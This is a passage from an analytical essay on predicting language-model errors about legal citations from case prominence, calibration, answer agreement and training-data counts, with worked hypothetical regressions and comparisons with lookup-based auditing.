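Here *k* is the case's in-degree and *a* is its age. *C*, *J* and *T* are adjustments for the level of court, the jurisdiction and the task, such as naming the author. The squared term allows for more errors on both very old and very new cases, a pattern Dahl and colleagues found. Software chooses the parameter values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

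An invented example shows what the in-degree term does. Suppose a model makes errors on 70% of cases with 10 citations, and the log-odds of an error fall by 0.8 with each tenfold increase in citations. At 10 citations, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. At 100 citations they are 0.05, which is an error rate of 51%. At 1,000 citations they are −0.75, or 32%, and at 10,000 they are −1.55, or 17%.

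Uncited decisions need a separate adjustment because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The effect of in-degree should be allowed to vary by task, because opinions that cite a case repeat its reporter citation but rarely name its author. It should also be allowed to vary with age, because a recent decision's citation count is a poor measure of how much attention it has had.

The regression needs a separate category for abstentions. GPT-4 declined to answer on many district court cases, and those cases would otherwise be counted as safe.

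### Why the predictors need a joint estimate

Supreme Court decisions tend to have many citations and district court decisions few, so the slope in a regression on in-degree alone will include part of the effect of the court. Suppose the hypothetical slope of −0.8 is correct, and the log-odds of error are also 1 lower for a Supreme Court decision than for a district court decision with the same in-degree. If every district court decision in the sample has 10 citations and every Supreme Court decision has 1,000, the error rates will be 70% for the district courts and 15% for the Supreme Court.

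A regression on in-degree alone would fit a line through those two points, with a slope of −1.3 instead of −0.8. It would then predict a 15% error rate for a district court decision with 1,000 citations, when the true rate is 32%. These are the decisions for which a lawyer would most want a forecast based on more than the name of the court.

Adding court level to the regression can't separate its effect from that of citations if every higher court decision in the sample is cited more than every lower court decision. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows a strong pattern of this kind in its collection of decisions on fair use, a defence to copyright claims. District court cases cluster at low PageRank values, while a few Supreme Court landmarks have far higher values. A random sample will contain few heavily cited district court decisions, so a researcher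 should select some deliberately.

The choice of prominence measure matters more in some networks than in others. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) compared citation count, PageRank and authority score for provisions of Ukrainian law. PageRank had a rank correlation of 0.70 with citation count but only 0.34 with authority score. Article 19 of the constitution ranks 42nd by citation count and 3rd by PageRank. Where the measures differ this much, a researcher should fit the regression with each one and keep whichever predicts best on new cases.

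### Testing on unseen courts and newer models

A regression usually fits the answers used to estimate it better than it fits new ones, so it is standard to set some answers aside for testing. Splitting them at random would make the test too lenient here, because questions about the same case could end up in both groups. The test would then partly measure how well the regression fits cases already used to estimate it.

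Leaving out a whole court would be a harder test and closer to real use. If the regression is fitted without any answers about the Ninth Circuit, it has no adjustment for that circuit and must rely on the case's in-degree, age and court level. The D.C. Circuit would be an especially revealing test, because models did worst on it despite its influence.

Ranking and calibration both matter in such a test. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions are well calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that, for example, roughly 30% of answers with a predicted risk of about 30% are wrong.

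With a newer language model, the forecasts could still rank cases correctly but be poorly calibrated. Suppose the new model lowers the log-odds of an error by 2 for every case. The invented rates of 70%, 51% and 32% become 24%, 12% and 6%, so the old forecasts are three to five times too high. Re-estimating *b*₀ from a few hundred checked answers would correct this, but it would not correct a change in the slope. Slopes do seem to differ between models, as Giordano and Razniewski found when they compared popular and obscure subjects.

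A model with a high AUROC can also perform poorly on its top-ranked predictions. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* used citation data from 2007 to 2019 to predict which provisions would be among the 1,000 most cited in 2020 to 2026. Its logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.9984, yet only 65 of its top 100 picks were correct. Most of the pairs used to calculate such an AUROC are easy to rank because they compare a leading provision with one that courts rarely cite. For someone with time to check 100 citations, accuracy in the top 100 matters more than AUROC.

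### The model's own confidence

In-degree has to compete with signals from the language model itself. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question ten more times, with a setting that makes answers vary, and counting how many of the ten matched the model's main answer. They then compared this share with how often the model was right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two:

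ECE = E[ |*X* − E[*Y* | *X*]| ]

where *X* is the confidence and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Over all tasks with known answers, the error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors about cases, but its confidence was a worse guide than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

Dahl and colleagues report that calibration is worse for lower courts. GPT-4's results with examples in the prompt support this on only one of the four tasks that cover all three court levels.

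| Calibration error, GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Appeals | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| Court | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 |
| Reporter citation | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Author | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.320 |

The exception is the question about which court decided a case, where the reporter citation in the prompt gives away every Supreme Court answer.

Low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful for finding errors. PaLM 2's calibration error on district court reporter citations was only 0.001, because it was wrong about 99.9% of the time and its confidence was low, as its repeated answers almost never agreed. That confidence was accurate, but it could not separate correct answers from wrong ones because almost no answers were correct.

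The same problem affects the researchers' attempted remedy, which was to rescale each model's confidence after the fact. This cut GPT-4's calibration error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035, in Llama 2's case by lowering all its confidence scores to below 0.3. Such rescaling keeps answers in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking within a task. The study reports no AUROC, and its published results don't show whether confidence or PageRank identifies errors better. Adding confidence to the regression would answer that. If *b*₁ then shrank to nearly zero, prominence would add little to what the model's own answers already reveal.

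The two signals may work better together. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. Adding popularity data to the models' confidence scores cut the calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. Among wrong answers, confidence was generally higher when the answer was popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question, so a model may be most confident in a wrong legal answer when that answer is a famous case.

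That improvement probably overstates the value of popularity, since Dahl and colleagues achieved a similar reduction for GPT-4 by rescaling alone. Ni and colleagues' other measure of how well confidence matched correctness improved less, from 77% to 84%. Wrong answers were also sometimes less popular than right ones. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, the person it named typically had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, while the real director had pages in 21.

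### Agreement among repeated answers

In their comparison of three cities, Curran and colleagues recorded how many of the ten responses to each question were identical to the most common one. The rank correlation between this number and the hallucination rate was −0.891, or −0.939 for major errors only. It was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.596.

These correlations look far stronger than anything reported for citation counts, but they apparently use the average error rate at each level of agreement, which gives at most ten data points. Averaging removes the variation between individual answers. Suppose the error rate fell evenly from 60% at the lowest level of agreement to 51% at the highest, with equal numbers of answers at each level. The correlation would be −1, the strongest possible, but the AUROC would be only about 0.53.

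Curran and colleagues also used the setting that makes answers vary least and counted responses as agreeing only if they matched word for word, so two responses with the same legal content but different phrasing counted as disagreement. Comparing the provisions cited or the rules described might give a better signal.

Still, the result matters here because nearly all the errors were misstatements, which a search for the law's name would miss. The method requires ten answers for every question, and some errors remain. Dahl and colleagues' calibration results show overconfidence, meaning that models often repeated the same wrong answer. Computing in-degree takes almost no work once someone has built the network.

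### Counts from the training text

If in-degree stands in for how often a case appears in the training text, counting those appearances directly should work better. That requires access to the training text, which the developers of the leading closed models don't provide. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used RedPajama, a family of small models whose developers released about 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. They indexed that text and counted how often short word sequences and key phrases from each question and answer appeared in it.

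On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model gave its own answer predicted them better. The next table shows how often a simple decision tree classified answers correctly, using either that probability alone or a fuller set of features that included the counts. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

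| Question set | Answer probability alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA (answers in a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on Natural Questions is the least certain, because results there varied widely between runs and a simple cut-off on the answer's probability already scored 64%.

String counts predicted errors only weakly for general questions, but they could do better for law. Zhang and colleagues averaged counts over fragments such as "Published on Feb", which reveal little about whether a model has learned the answer. A string like "466 U.S. 668" refers to a single place in the reports. Nobody seems to have compared counts of such strings with a model's errors.

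Even perfect counts would miss some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested a small Llama model and found that, for the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were wrong but drew on real associations with the subject, and 94% were wrong and did not. For the most popular subjects, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Popularity therefore predicts errors overall, with the total falling from 95% to 48%. But among answers that draw on real associations, including the correct ones, about a fifth are wrong for both groups of subjects, so popularity does little to identify these errors. Applying *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law is probably an error of this kind.

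### Why not just look the case up?

Anyone who can find a case's in-degree already has a database of cases and could check whether the case is in it. This is a strong objection to predicting errors from in-degree, because a search takes less work and is far more reliable than any regression for deciding whether a well-documented case exists.

Lookup is less conclusive for obscure authorities. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a citation graph. When checked against the smaller version, built from about 467,000 citations, 15 to 21% of the provisions cited by four models appeared to be invented. With the larger version, built from 331 million citations, the figure fell to between 0.1 and 1.1%. Ovcharov traced 54 of the provisions missing from the smaller graph and found that all were real.

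Rarely cited provisions are the first to go missing. If a graph includes a random share *f* of all citations, a provision with *k* citations appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

When *f* is 1%, a provision with 10 citations has about a 10% chance of appearing, while one with 1,000 is almost certain to. Counting failed lookups as errors would therefore exaggerate the effect of obscurity.

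The larger graph lacked only four of the provisions that the models cited. Two had article numbers beyond the end of their codes, one was real but otherwise uncited, and Ovcharov could not classify the last, which lawmakers may have repealed. A failed lookup could therefore mean that a provision was invented, that it was repealed, or that the database has a gap.

Looking up a citation shows only whether the authority exists, not whether it supports the proposition it is cited for. Demir mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Checking propositions means reading the opinions, and no court or law firm can do that for every citation it receives. Prediction could help them decide which opinions to read.

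Suppose an auditor has 1,000 citations to real cases, of which 200 are to obscure decisions, and that 10% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800 misstate the case. The auditor would find about 7 misstatements by checking 200 citations at random and 20 by checking the 200 obscure ones. Liu and colleagues note that less canonical cases can take longer to verify. If each obscure case took twice as long, in the time needed to check 200 of the other citations the auditor would still find about 10 misstatements by checking only obscure cases, and about 6 by checking at random.

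To estimate the overall error rate, an auditor must also read some well-known cases and weight the results by each case's chance of being selected. Otherwise the audit will miss the errors that prominence can't predict. The regression for misstatements would need other features, such as whether a later court has overruled the case, since prominence might raise the risk for an overruled decision.

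The case for using prediction to decide when to search is weaker. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found in tests on Thai law that once a model had a search tool, how often it invented provisions depended on whether it searched. If searching takes few resources, the simplest rule is to search every time. Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when a question's subject was below some level of popularity. *When to Retrieve* (2024) applied that rule to a small Llama 2 model and found that the best threshold sent 99.86% of questions to search, so it avoided almost no searches.

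The invented regression leads to much the same conclusion for a careful lawyer. If the model may answer from memory only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, a case would need about 64,000 citations to qualify. No American case in Smith's count had more than about 17,000. A threshold on in-degree is useful only if the model is accurate enough to be trusted on some cases but not others. It could then reduce the number of searches made by a tool with limited steps, or be used to decide when a model without search should abstain.

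### Predicting invented cases

All of this assumes that the case exists. Giving invented cases an in-degree of zero would spoil the test, because the regression would simply classify zeros as false. Its AUROC would look excellent, but only because the zeros already recorded which cases a lookup had failed to find.

The alternative is to predict from the request, before the model writes anything. The outcome is then whether the response contains a fabrication, and the predictors describe the question:

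- how many real decisions a database search finds on the point, and their typical in-degree
- the court and period that the user asked for
- whether the prompt demands citations, and how many
- whether any of the decisions supports the proposition

Schwartz's requests in *Mata* would have scored as high risk on several of these, because he kept asking for cases on a rule for which his side cited no existing authority. Naboulsi's results suggest that the last item on the list should get the most weight, because in law the lack of any correct citation raised the fabrication rate far more than obscurity did.

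Whether any decision supports the proposition is the hardest factor to measure in advance. Someone who has read enough to know that none does no longer needs a forecast. Counting the close matches in a database search takes less work, but it is untested as a substitute.

One advantage of using features of the request, rather than features of the cases a model cites, is that they stay the same when the model changes. In Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment, GPT-3.5 cited much better-known cases than GPT-4o, so a predictor built on GPT-3.5's citations would have included few of the lesser-known cases that GPT-4o tends to cite.

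After the model has answered, a few features of an invented citation can hint that it is false, such as a close resemblance to a famous name. Its format is almost no help, since every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from their trained model's responses passed an automatic format check.
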